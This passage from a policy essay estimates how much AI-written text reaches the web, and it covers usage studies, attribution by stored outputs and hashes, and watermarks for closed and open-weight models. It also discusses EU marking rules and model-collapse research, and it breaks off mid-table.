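Dividing by the average length of a page converts the result to a number of pages. The second term excludes code, private advice and anything else the user wanted only for themselves. The last term accounts for pages that their owners later delete or replace.

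The table works through one month's output for an invented provider, checked a year later. It assumes 800 tokens per page.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens generated | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Prose meant for others | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Share published | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| Share still online | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Pages online | 750,000 | 20 million | 450 million |

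The provider knows the first figure almost exactly, but the highest estimate is still 600 times the lowest. If the provider also knew that customers published exactly 2% of the prose, that ratio would fall to six. Knowing the other two shares exactly instead would reduce it only to 100.

The published share is so uncertain because publication usually happens outside the provider's service. If a shop owner copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a website, the provider's records look the same as if the owner had closed the window without using it. People also discard most of their drafts. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. If each round returned a complete 800-word draft, the provider would record 10,400 words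 for one 800-word post. But in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the median session that produced a post contained only one human prompt.

### What token totals include

Google has disclosed the largest token counts. In 2025, Google's *Q3 earnings call* put the monthly total at over 1,300 trillion, up from the 980 trillion announced that July. By May 2026 the total had passed 3,200 trillion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives a separate figure for Google's API, through which other companies' software uses its models. That traffic had grown 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 1,400 trillion a month.

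These totals can't be used directly in the chain. With the shares in the middle column, 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month would imply about 6.4 billion new pages online each month, which is implausible for one company. The estimate is this high partly because Google reports tokens "processed", which normally includes text the model reads. If a user uploads a report of 30,000 tokens and asks for a summary of 300, the total rises by 30,300. Many models also write long hidden reasoning before they answer. The Decoder argued that the 1.3 quadrillion figure mostly reflected computing effort, and that token consumption was growing faster than actual use. An auditor would need a count of the visible output alone, which providers could extract from their billing records if they charge separately for input and output.

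### What people ask chatbots to write

Usage studies are the best evidence on the second term, the share of output that is prose meant for others. The United Nations University (UNU) summarises an OpenAI study of ChatGPT messages up to mid-2025, in which writing fell from 36% to 24% of all messages but still made up about 40% of work messages. Two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, critique or translate text the user had supplied, so only about 8% of all messages were requests for new text.

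OpenAI now updates its data regularly. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, still lists writing among the three leading uses, along with practical guidance and information-seeking. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that creating written and visual materials remained the leading use at work but was losing share, yet it also lists "content creation" among the fastest-growing work tasks. Both could be true if the first category is much broader than the second, but they give little idea of whether people are producing more text for the web.

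The June edition of Anthropic's series is the first to classify what Claude produced. It covers Claude's chat app and Cowork, a tool for longer tasks. About a third of conversations produced written deliverables such as documents and presentations, including 15% that produced documents and reports. Another 17% produced explanations, and about a sixth produced code and technical work.

A share of conversations is still different from a share of tokens. Among work conversations, those that produced an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. One app could use as many tokens as 15 explanations. Multiplying a provider's token total by the one-third figure would give the wrong amount of prose unless written deliverables were of average length.

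The categories also provide very little evidence of publication. Anthropic cautions that the type of an output doesn't show what it is for. A "report" could be a public web page or a memo for a few colleagues. The categories closest to publication are marketing content and blog posts, and Anthropic classified about four in five conversations of each kind as work. But a finished blog post could still end up on a company's internal site, go out in a subscriber newsletter or never be used.

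These studies are least informative about the customers most likely to publish in bulk. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026, but only from accounts that individuals usually manage, and it excludes ChatGPT's business plans and Codex. Anthropic also studies its API traffic, but not from customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service. API customers are more likely to hand over a whole task, a pattern that the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index* found in 77% of business uses of the API and about 50% of uses on Claude's website.

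An invented example shows how much this gap could matter by dividing the middle column's trillion tokens of prose among three kinds of customer.

| Customers | Prose generated, in tokens | Share published | Published tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People using the chat app | 900 billion | 0.5% | 4.5 billion |
| Website builders | 30 billion | 40% | 12 billion |
| Other businesses | 70 billion | 5% | 3.5 billion |
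| Total | 1 trillion | 2% | 20 billion |

Website builders account for 3% of the prose but 60% of what gets published. A provider that studied only its chat app would find that 0.5% of the app's prose gets published, and would underestimate its total published prose by a factor of four.

### Searching stored outputs

A provider that keeps its outputs can check whether a particular web page matches one of them, rather than relying only on estimates. Krishna and colleagues proposed this method in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). The provider saves every output. When someone submits a text, software finds the saved output closest to it in meaning, and if the similarity exceeds a cutoff, the text counts as the provider's. Because paraphrasing mostly preserves meaning, this method can identify reworded text that an ordinary detector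 misses.

Krishna and colleagues tested the method on a store of 15 million outputs. It caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs, depending on the setting, with a false positive rate of 1% on human text. A real store would be far larger. ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU, and at one reply per message it would produce 15 million outputs in under nine minutes. The more outputs a store holds, the more likely a human-written page is to resemble one by chance. The risk is greatest on the most generic subjects. For example, a provider and its rivals may each have generated thousands of guides to choosing a garden hose, all with much the same meaning, and a human-written guide could match outputs in all of their stores.

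Matching exact wording distinguishes sources better. Instead of the full text, a provider could store a short code, called a hash, for every run of 20 consecutive words, and an auditor could compute the same codes for web pages. An 800-word page contains 781 such runs. If an editor replaced 10% of the words at random, about 95 runs would remain intact, and if the editor replaced 25%, two or three would on average. Two people rarely write the same 20 words in a row by chance, so a few matches would be strong evidence once the auditor had excluded quotations and standard notices. The method would still miss text that had been translated or completely rewritten.

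A match doesn't show who wrote the words first. When someone pastes in an essay and asks for a spelling check, the model returns nearly the whole essay, and the provider stores it as output. If the essay appears online, it will match. Comparing each output with its prompt would reveal most of these cases, so the store needs to include prompts too.

A provider could also search the web for text from its own records, which would measure the missing publication share directly. Suppose it draws 10,000 pieces of prose at random and finds 200 of them on public pages. The publication share is then 2%, with a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points. The true share would be higher, because the search would miss some edited copies and any pages that the search engine had never indexed. Google would be well placed to do this, since it runs both a large model and a search engine. No provider appears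 to have published such a study.

### The ledger as a standard

Song and Shahabi judge watermarks against an ideal record of a model's output, which they call a ledger. It lists every prompt and response in order, and nobody can alter or remove an entry. The strictest rule for attributing text to the provider, verbatim attribution, counts only exact passages from a response. A "robust" rule also counts altered copies. Together, the ledger and the chosen rule always determine whether a text is the provider's.

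That answer depends on the date. If a person publishes a sentence in March and the model happens to generate the same sentence in April, the verbatim rule makes it attributable to the provider from April on. An auditor would therefore need to check each page against the ledger as it stood when the page first appeared.

Song and Shahabi treat a watermark as a compact substitute for the ledger. The detector has only the text and a key, and tries to give the answer that the ledger would have given. They call a watermark faithful if, for any text that someone could feasibly produce,

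probability (detector's answer ≠ ledger's answer) ≈ 0

The detector's answer has to match the ledger's even for someone who has already used the model and the detector many times to look for a mismatch. If the ledger's answer is yes and the detector's is no, the watermark has failed at robustness, as when editing destroys the mark. The reverse error, such as a forged mark, is a failure of soundness.

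Song and Shahabi describe direct access to the ledger as unrealistic, but even a partial ledger could help measure how often a watermark survives on published pages. A provider could find published copies of a few thousand stored outputs, run its watermark test on them and report the share it detected. That share would reflect customers' actual edits, which laboratory tests can only simulate.

### Records that nobody keeps

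Stored conversations contain medical questions, business plans and private letters, so keeping them all just for a count would create a serious privacy risk. European data-protection law also limits how long companies may keep personal data and often gives people the right to have it erased. Storing hashes instead reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because someone who suspected that a person wrote a particular sentence could compute its hash and look for a match.

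Deletion affects the count unevenly. If a provider erases outputs after 30 days, it can still match a product page that goes online the same afternoon but not a book chapter that appears a year later. Under some business customers' contracts, the provider keeps no prompts or responses. These customers' tokens appear in the billing records, but neither the provider nor an auditor can search the text. If these customers publish a larger share of their outputs than others do, the publication share measured from the remaining records will be too low.

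Intermediaries cause a different gap. When a plumber uses a website builder to create a service page, the model's provider may see only a large customer making millions of requests. The company that runs the builder knows which plumber asked, whether the page went live and whether it is still online. It could supply the last two terms of the chain for such text from its own logs, without searching the web.

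A regulator could collect these logs from the largest builders and marketing tools, but would need to know which model wrote each page. Some tools switch between several models to save money, and may not record which one wrote the final version. If the builder and the model provider both reported a page, the regulator would have to avoid counting it twice. Neither the chain nor model providers' logs would cover models that people run on their own computers.

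### When the source reports on itself

Most of these figures come from the company whose output they describe. Google announces its token totals as evidence of success, but under a quota it would have a reason to report lower ones. Providers also choose the categories in their usage studies and run the software that sorts conversations into them. Researchers can download OpenAI's aggregated results, but can't read the conversations to check whether a "writing" request was for a web page.

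Some of the chain is easy to audit. Revenue from business customers should roughly match the tokens billed to them, so a provider would have trouble hiding a large part of that output. To test a search of stored outputs, an auditor could buy 1,000 articles through ordinary accounts and marketing tools, publish them on unconnected websites and see how many the provider reports. A report of 600 would suggest that the search misses about 40% of such articles.

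The publication share is harder to audit because a provider may not know it. A limit that counted only the pages a provider knows about would reward it for not looking. The regulator could instead assume a high share, such as 20%, until the provider documents a lower one. In the middle column of the first table, that assumption would raise the provider's count from 20 million pages to 200 million, giving it a strong reason to measure the actual share.

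## Open-weight models and the text no provider accounts for

When someone uses a downloaded open-weight model to generate garden-hose pages, the developer receives no copy, and auditors have no central log to search.

Google and Anthropic add their watermarks through the software that picks each token. People who run an open-weight model control this software themselves, so they can use a version that adds no watermark. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) warn that as open models catch up with closed ones, people can get equally good text without any provider's watermark.

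Users also change their copies of a model. They fine-tune it by training it further on texts they choose, merge it with other models by combining their parameters, or compress it to run on a smaller machine. Many then upload the result under a new name. Gloaguen and colleagues report almost 200,000 edited models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with over 200 million downloads.

### Whose model is it?

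Suppose a Chinese company releases a model, a programmer in Germany fine-tunes it to write marketing copy, a hosting company rents out the result, and a shop owner uses it to publish 5,000 pages. To apply the accounting identity, we must attribute those pages to one "system", but any of these four parties could be held responsible for it.

The original developer supplied most of the model's ability but doesn't know the pages exist. The programmer may have made the model much better at producing sales copy, but may be anonymous and has no record of who uses it. The hosting company has billing records and a customer's name, but doesn't know what the customer published. The shop owner knows which pages went online but may not know which model wrote them.

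Published usage figures already depend on whether a modified model is counted under its original developer or the company that modified it. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) ranks the makers of open-weight models by how many tokens their models handled on one service over about a year. DeepSeek comes first with 14.37 trillion. TNG, a German consultancy known for models it made by merging DeepSeek's, is listed separately with 1.13 trillion. Counting by original developer could therefore raise DeepSeek's total by as much as 8%.

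The hosting company is probably the most useful of the four for counting pages, because it has records and there are far fewer hosts than publishers. But no hosting company is involved when people run models on their own computers.

### How much text is missing

That study covers OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models run by different companies. Aubakirova and colleagues, who worked at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens. Open-weight models' share grew to about a third by late 2025.

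*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) cites a higher estimate, by Demirer and colleagues, that open-weight models accounted for about 48% of tokens, but adds that these models earned only about 15% of the money spent. On average, a token from a closed model therefore cost about five times as much as one from an open-weight model. If low prices appeal especially to people who publish in bulk, open-weight models' share of web pages could be higher than their share of tokens.

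It could also be much lower. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay and programming were unusually popular on OpenRouter, and neither produces many public web pages. The researchers couldn't read the requests or replies, so they couldn't check what customers published.

Like Google's totals, OpenRouter's token counts include the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a test of 26 models on 50 multi-step tasks, output made up 1.1% to 3.2% of the tokens processed. If open-weight models handled a third of all tokens, and output made up 3% of their tokens but 1% of closed models' tokens, open-weight models would have written 60% of the text.

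OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. In late 2025, Google processed as many tokens every two or three days as the whole study covers. If customers like OpenRouter's produced a tenth of the AI text on the web, and everyone else used closed models, open-weight models would account for about 3% of that text. If such customers produced all of it, the share would be about a third. Neither figure includes text from people who run models on their own computers.

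Download counts cover some of those people, but they are an even worse guide to how much text is published. One copy on a content farm's server could generate a million pages, while thousands of other copies might only run software tests or sit unused. A hosting company can also serve any number of customers after downloading a model once.

### Watermarks inside the weights

A developer can try to put the watermark in the model's weights, so that the model produces marked text whatever software runs it. One way is to train the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself, which is called distillation. Another is to edit the weights directly.

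Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, edit only the model's last layer. A model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a large matrix, U, to get a score for every possible next token. OpenStamp adds a secret offset, ΔW, to that matrix:

scores = (U + ΔW)h = Uh + ΔWh

The extra term, ΔWh, raises the scores of some tokens, much like the bonus for green tokens in an ordinary watermark. The favoured tokens vary with the meaning of the preceding text, which helps the mark survive paraphrasing. To test a page, the developer compares how probable its T tokens are under the marked and original models:

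score for the page = (1/T) × sum of log(probability under marked model / probability under original model)

Bakshi and colleagues detected at least 99% of marked 200-token news passages at a 1% false positive rate. After another model had paraphrased the passages, they still detected 91% of those from one marked model and 79% of those from another.

Changes to the model itself are harder for a watermark to survive. In the table, the false positive rate is 5% for Gloaguen and colleagues' tests and 1% for the others. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest tests of merging.

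| Change to the model | Marked text detected before | Detected after | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compression to 4-bit numbers | 99% | 98% to 99% | Gloaguen and colleagues |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 99% | 50% | Gloaguen and colleagues |
| Long fine-tuning on general web text | 99% | 22% | Gloaguen and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on one subject or language, tested on the same kind of text | about 98% | 15% to 25% | Scharff and colleagues |
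| The same fine-tuning, tested on other text | about 98% | 28% to 40% | Scharff and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions, tested on news (OpenStamp) | at least 99% | about 100% | Bakshi and colleagues |
| The same fine-tuning, tested on replies to instructions (OpenStamp) | not reported | 70% | Bakshi and colleagues |

Compression does almost no damage to the mark because it is designed to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Fine-tuning does the most, and it tends to weaken the mark more in the kind of writing the user trained for. A marketing firm that fine-tuned a model on product descriptions would probably lose most of the mark in the product descriptions it publishes.

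The merge with the unmarked original is a deliberately harsh test, since people usually merge models that all descend from the marked release. Scharff and colleagues simulated these more typical merges during training so that the watermark would survive them. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Gloaguen and colleagues also made a watermark more durable by training on about 9 billion tokens of marked text instead of 40 million. After long fine-tuning on general text, detection at a 1% false positive rate was 63% instead of 47%. Their model was very small, and training a large one this way would cost much more.

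Even a durable mark would be awkward to use in a census. A 1% false positive rate is too high for counting rarely used models, and a stricter cutoff would miss more of the weakened marks. OpenStamp's scores on unmarked text also vary with who or what wrote it, so no single cutoff guarantees a given false positive rate. The test requires running the model on every page. The original weights also have to stay private, so OpenStamp can't mark models whose original weights are already public.

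A surviving mark would identify only the original release, because everyone who downloads a model gets the same mark. In the marketing example, it would identify the Chinese company but not the programmer, the host or the shop.

### Subtracting the known providers

If nobody can count open-weight text directly, an auditor could try to calculate it as a remainder:

unaccounted text = total AI text − sum of the text attributed to known providers

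Suppose a country publishes 250,000 AI pages in a month, and three closed providers account for 200,000 of them. The estimates have these errors:

| | Estimated pages | Possible error in either direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All AI text | 250,000 | 25,000 (10%) |
| Provider A | 100,000 | 15,000 (15%) |
| Provider B | 60,000 | 9,000 (15%) |
| Provider C | 40,000 | 6,000 (15%) |
| Unaccounted for | 50,000 | up to 55,000 |

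At worst, the errors combine to give a remainder as low as −5,000 pages, which is impossible, or as high as 105,000. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the margin falls to about 31,000, so the remainder is between 19,000 and 81,000. If the three providers accounted for 225,000 pages instead, the remainder would be 25,000 with a margin of about 33,000.

These errors are small by current standards. The totals from the two large studies of English web pages differ by a factor of three, mostly because the studies counted different pages.

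The providers' errors probably wouldn't be independent either, because editing weakens all their watermarks. Suppose the auditor assumes that the watermark tests detect 70% of marked pages when they actually detect 60%. The providers' combined estimate then falls to about 171,000 pages, and the remainder rises from 50,000 to 79,000, even though open-weight models wrote no more pages.

The remainder also includes pages that open-weight models didn't produce. Some come from closed providers that don't watermark their text or share records. Others are human-written pages that the detector wrongly flagged and the correction failed to remove. If the total counts lightly edited pages but the watermark test misses them, the remainder also includes pages that ChatGPT only proofread.

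Other mistakes make the remainder too small. If 20,000 pages passed through two providers' models and are counted in full for each provider, the remainder falls from 50,000 to 30,000. An auditor who attributes text by style will also count open-weight text as a closed provider's when the two are similar. In Desai and colleagues' study, for example, models usually attributed the Kimi K3 texts to Claude. A remainder of 50,000 could therefore be far from the true amount of open-weight text, and even a correct figure wouldn't show how much came from each model.

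### Would a limit push publishers to open models?

A limit on closed providers alone would give heavy publishers a reason to switch to open-weight models. In the same example, suppose a limit leads customers to publish 40,000 fewer pages with the three closed providers but 30,000 more with open-weight models. The providers' count falls by 20%, but the total falls by only 4%. Text that no provider accounts for rises from 50,000 pages to 80,000, a third of the new total.

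Aubakirova and colleagues argue that switching is easy because capable new open models can attract heavy use within weeks. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month, and that the median application sent all its tokens to one. Both can be true, because a business can use one model at a time and still replace it quickly. Not everyone has left closed models despite the large price gap, so quality or convenience must matter to many customers. A mild limit might lead few of them to switch to open models, but one that blocked bulk publishing could lead most of the people it was meant to restrain to switch.

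Exempting open-weight developers would also reward a company for giving up control of its model. It could release the weights and no longer be held responsible for the text the model produces, even if it still made money from services around the model.

The case against including developers of open-weight models is that they can't count or stop what others generate. A limit based on all text from a model and its descendants would make a university that released a model liable for pages published by strangers. Requiring durable watermarks in weights would add training and testing costs that large companies can absorb more easily than small ones, which could reduce competition. The requirement wouldn't affect copies people already have, and publishers could use an unmarked model from a country without it.

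Research on this subject also depends on open weights. The three watermark studies in the table all used Meta's downloadable Llama models, and the attribution method ATLAS adapts one of Alibaba's Qwen models. If fewer developers released their weights, outsiders would have fewer models to test these methods on.

Putting the duty on hosting companies and website builders avoids some of these problems. They control the software that picks each token, so they can add an ordinary watermark and keep records even when the model's developer did neither. This would miss text generated on private computers, but it would cover open-weight text from commercial services. It would also require nothing of a research group that only publishes weights.

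### How marking rules treat open-weight developers

European law comes fairly close to that arrangement. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems to ensure that their systems' output is marked. Downloadable weights are a model, which somebody still has to build into a system. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other duties but not from Article 50. A website builder that offers a writing tool based on a downloaded Qwen model therefore has to ensure that the tool's output is marked, while Alibaba would not generally have that duty just for releasing the weights.

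The second draft of the voluntary code of practice asked less of model developers than the first. According to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the first draft expected them to implement machine-readable marking. The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) only encouraged signatories to do so, to help companies that build on their models. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* notes that model developers can sign the code even though Article 50 doesn't directly bind them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a guide to the final version of June 2026, says the code adds no obligations beyond those in the Act.

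The second draft let system providers rely on a mark that the model's developer had added, but kept them responsible for the result. Given the fine-tuning tests, a company that adapts a marked model would be unwise to assume that the mark is still there. It could add its own watermark as the system generates text, which is more reliable for any service that runs on a company's servers. It is less clear how the rules apply to a shop owner who runs downloaded weights with free software at home, and a regulator would have trouble finding out that the system exists.

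## How AI text in training data can degrade later models

Developers train new language models on text from the web, so one model's output can become part of the next model's training data. If this makes later models worse, that harm is separate from the time readers waste on AI text. Researchers call severe degradation of this kind model collapse, and have studied it mostly in simple statistical settings, where they can calculate what each round of training loses.

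### A loop with 100 numbers

A simple simulation draws 100 random numbers from a normal distribution, or bell curve, and calculates their average and their variance, which measures how widely they spread. These two figures define a new bell curve. The simulation then draws 100 numbers from the new curve and repeats the process. Each curve acts like a model that learns only from its predecessor's output.

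The variance tends to shrink because the numbers in a sample lie closer to their own average than to the true one. With the standard maximum-likelihood formula and n numbers per round:

expected variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With n = 100, the loss is 1% a round, which leaves about 37% of the variance after 100 rounds. This is an average over many runs, and a few that keep much more variance raise it. A typical run keeps about 13%.

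Extreme values disappear fastest. At the start, about one draw in 22 falls more than two standard deviations from the centre. When 37% of the variance is left, only about one in 1,000 falls beyond that same distance, assuming the centre hasn't moved. In a language model, the equivalent would be losing rare facts, unusual phrasing and minority dialects.

Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 numbers per round, only 1% of the variance disappears in 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that samples that grow quickly enough can keep the error within a fixed limit. If the sample doubles each round, the expected squared error in the estimated average never exceeds twice that of the first estimate. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, similarly concludes that this kind of loop leads to collapse unless the data grow fast enough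 or remain available in later rounds.

### The first language-model experiments

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a 2023 preprint and a 2024 article in *Nature*. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of the research, describes the preprint's main language experiment. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of text called wikitext2. They then fine-tuned a series of successors on text that the models had generated.

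Perplexity on real text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well, rose at first. It then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. Later models increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also began to produce some that it would never have generated.

That is a clear deterioration, but milder than popular accounts suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues quote press coverage that compared the process to inbreeding and called even small amounts of AI text poisonous. The experiment was also unusually harsh because each generation's output replaced the training data of the one before, whereas developers who train on the web still have the older pages.

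### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens when the old data stay in the training set. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. Depending on the version of the experiment, the next model trained either on the new stories alone or on the original stories plus everything generated since.

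The error on the test stories rose with each round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. Adding stories also gave the models more text to train on, so the researchers ran a third version with equally large but entirely synthetic collections. The error still rose, though more slowly, so the extra volume alone doesn't explain the benefit of keeping the original stories.

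Accumulation also helped models that generate molecular structures and faces, though the error for faces still rose slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so it tests whether models drift from their starting data and provides less evidence about the loss of diverse human writing.

The mathematics is easiest to follow for a single average. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, work out the case in which only the first batch is real and every later batch comes from the latest estimate. If all batches stay in the pool, the batch added in round k makes up 1/k of it. Its random error therefore shifts the estimate by only 1/k as much as it would alone, and adds 1/k² to the expected squared error:

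total error = first-round error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table compares this with the two versions that discard the real data and gives each error as a multiple of the first-round error.

| Rounds | Replace with an equal synthetic batch | Replace with an ever larger synthetic batch | Keep everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
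| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the error also has a finite limit in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Accumulation limits the damage here but does not prevent it, because ignoring every synthetic batch would keep the error at 1.

People keep adding new human text to the web, so Amin and colleagues model each new batch of data as containing a fixed share of synthetic text. If that share is below one half, the error falls at the same rate as with clean data but stays higher. Their formula implies that with 25% synthetic data, a learner eventually needs about twice as much data to reach the same accuracy as it would with clean data. At 40%, it needs about five times as much. Above one half, the error falls at a slower rate. With 75% synthetic data, the number of rounds must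 quadruple to halve the squared error, whereas with clean data it must only double.

These figures apply to a learner that can't tell the two kinds of data apart and gives every item equal weight. Amin and colleagues also study a simple classification task in which a learner repeatedly picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on all its data. Once more than half of the new labels are synthetic, this learner can stop improving, even though correct labels keep arriving. Other learning methods reach the right rule at any level of contamination, given unlimited computing time, so the damage depends on the training method as well as the text.

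### The 1% result

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* seems to conflict with a paper published six months later. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, conclude that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, in the sense that ever larger training sets stop improving the model. They mix real data with data from a source that follows a slightly different rule, and fit one model to the mixture. With a very large data set:

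extra error ≈ (synthetic share)² × mismatch

The mismatch is the average squared difference between the two rules' answers. The squared error is proportional to the square of the wrong rule's share of the data, because the model learns a blend of the rules. If 10% of the data follow the wrong rule, the blend lies a tenth of the way towards it, and the squared error is a hundredth of the mismatch. More data in the same proportions can't remove this error, because it only makes the model learn the blend more precisely.

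A floor on the error can still be very low. When AI text makes up 1% of the training data, the floor is one ten-thousandth of the mismatch. At 25% it is about 6%, and at 50% it is a quarter. The headline figure of 1% is correct in that a floor exists at that share, but a developer can infer little from it about whether the floor matters.

The two papers reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions.

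| | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Dohmatob and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds of training | Many | One |
| Source of synthetic data | The previous models in the series | A separate source with a fixed mismatch |
| Effect of more data per round | The synthetic data become more accurate | The mismatch stays the same |
| Meaning of collapse | Error grows without limit | More data can't remove the error |

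AI text on the web probably contains both errors from limited training data and a fixed mismatch with human writing. The errors should shrink as developers train on more data. But developers also shape their models' tone on purpose, and users often choose settings that favour the most probable words. In the story experiments, one such setting made the error rise faster. More training data won't remove the differences these choices create, so they behave more like a fixed mismatch.

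Dohmatob and colleagues also find that a given mismatch can harm larger models more, although the trend may reverse beyond a certain size. They report that experiments with GPT-2 on children's stories support the theory. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) describes a test on ordinary web text, with ten rounds of retraining at five shares of synthetic text. Its fitted equation implies that perplexity rises by about 2% over ten rounds at a 10% share and by 57% at a 50% share. The equation assumes that damage grows with the square of the share, so its good fit only weakly supports that pattern.

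Accumulation doesn't guarantee safety either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that accumulation keeps errors small for a broad class of well-behaved models, even as the share of real data approaches zero. But Barzilai and Shamir also construct models that learn very well from real data and can fail as soon as the second round, even with all the original data still in the pool. They believe that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions for safety, at least approximately, but the proof doesn't establish this for commercial language models.

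### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They also forecast what will happen to models trained on a growing mixture of human and AI text.

| What counts as collapse | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Error rises catastrophically | Unlikely |
| Error rises at all | No separate forecast |
| Error grows without limit over successive rounds | Unlikely |
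| Variety shrinks towards zero | No separate forecast |
| Extra data bring smaller or different gains | Possible |
| Distinct kinds of content merge or vanish | Some loss, of unknown size |
| Rare content vanishes | Some loss, of unknown size |
| Models produce content that real data would not contain | No separate forecast |

Researchers disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture that included its own output. The generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. The OPT-125M experiment can be read in the same two ways.

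The definitions also imply very different time scales. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a model that copies the proportions of items in its training data, with each round's output replacing the previous data. The number of rounds before only one item remains grows with the size of the data set. For a data set as large as all public text, they estimate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of this total collapse.

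Rare items can vanish much sooner. In the same setting, an item that appears once among a billion has a 37% chance of being left out of the next sample of a billion, and it cannot reappear after that. The chance is almost the same with a trillion items and a sample of a trillion. A regulator worried only about total collapse could safely ignore the problem, but one worried about rare knowledge could do so only if developers kept the original data.

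*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a survey by Xie and Hu (2026), describes collapse as generally irreversible. This makes sense for a series of models if the original data are lost. A developer who still has those data can train a new model on them, although that may be expensive.

### Models that train on each other

Most of this research studies a single series of models, each learning from its predecessors. But on the web, a new Claude model may learn from pages written by GPT and Gemini, and their successors may learn from Claude. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents these interactions as a network, where an arrow from one model to another means the second trains on the first's output. The network also includes stable sources, which are either natural data or models that nobody updates.

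Some models, such as a group that train only on each other, may have no chain of arrows leading to them from any stable source. Wu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these models eventually collapse, as does every model that learns from them directly or indirectly, but no others do.

In one of their examples, three models train only on each other's output. A fourth trains mostly on natural data but also takes some text from one of the three, and it collapses too. In another example, four models learn from a fifth that nobody updates, and none of the five collapses. If the fifth then starts learning from one of the four, those two have only each other to learn from, and all five collapse, including one that also trains on natural data.

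The result is less alarming for the web than these examples suggest. If every developer includes some human text, every model has a link to a stable source, and the theorem predicts no collapse. The theorem also describes only what happens after unlimited rounds, assuming each supplier always provides at least some minimum share of the data, so it doesn't show how bad a model will be after five generations. Wu and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data and two standard image datasets, which are very different from a population of commercial language models.

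They also use a strict definition of collapse. A model collapses if its error, divided by the error it would have had after training on the same amount of natural data, grows without limit. The estimate that "keeps everything" does poorly by this comparison. After 100 rounds, its squared error is only 1.63 times the first-round figure, but about 160 times what 100 batches of real data would have given.

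Wu and colleagues know of only one earlier study of models that learn from each other. In that study, Vu and colleagues (2025) examined linear regression in a network where every model learns from all the others. Their results suggest that this exchange can improve the models while making them more alike. A provider's text could therefore improve a rival's model but also reduce variety.

### One provider's share of the damage

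The network theorem identifies which models collapse, but it gives no basis for dividing the damage among the models that contributed to it. In the first example, cutting one link would keep the fourth model from collapsing. The provider at the other end of that link supplied the harmful text, but some of the errors in that text came from the two models upstream.

The formula for a fixed mismatch is more useful here because it can cover several providers. Suppose two providers each supply 10% of a new model's training data, and the rest is human text. Suppose also that each provider's mismatch is 100 in some unit of error, and that the developer replaces any text it removes with human text.

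| How the two providers' errors relate | Damage from both | Damage from A alone | Damage avoided by removing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
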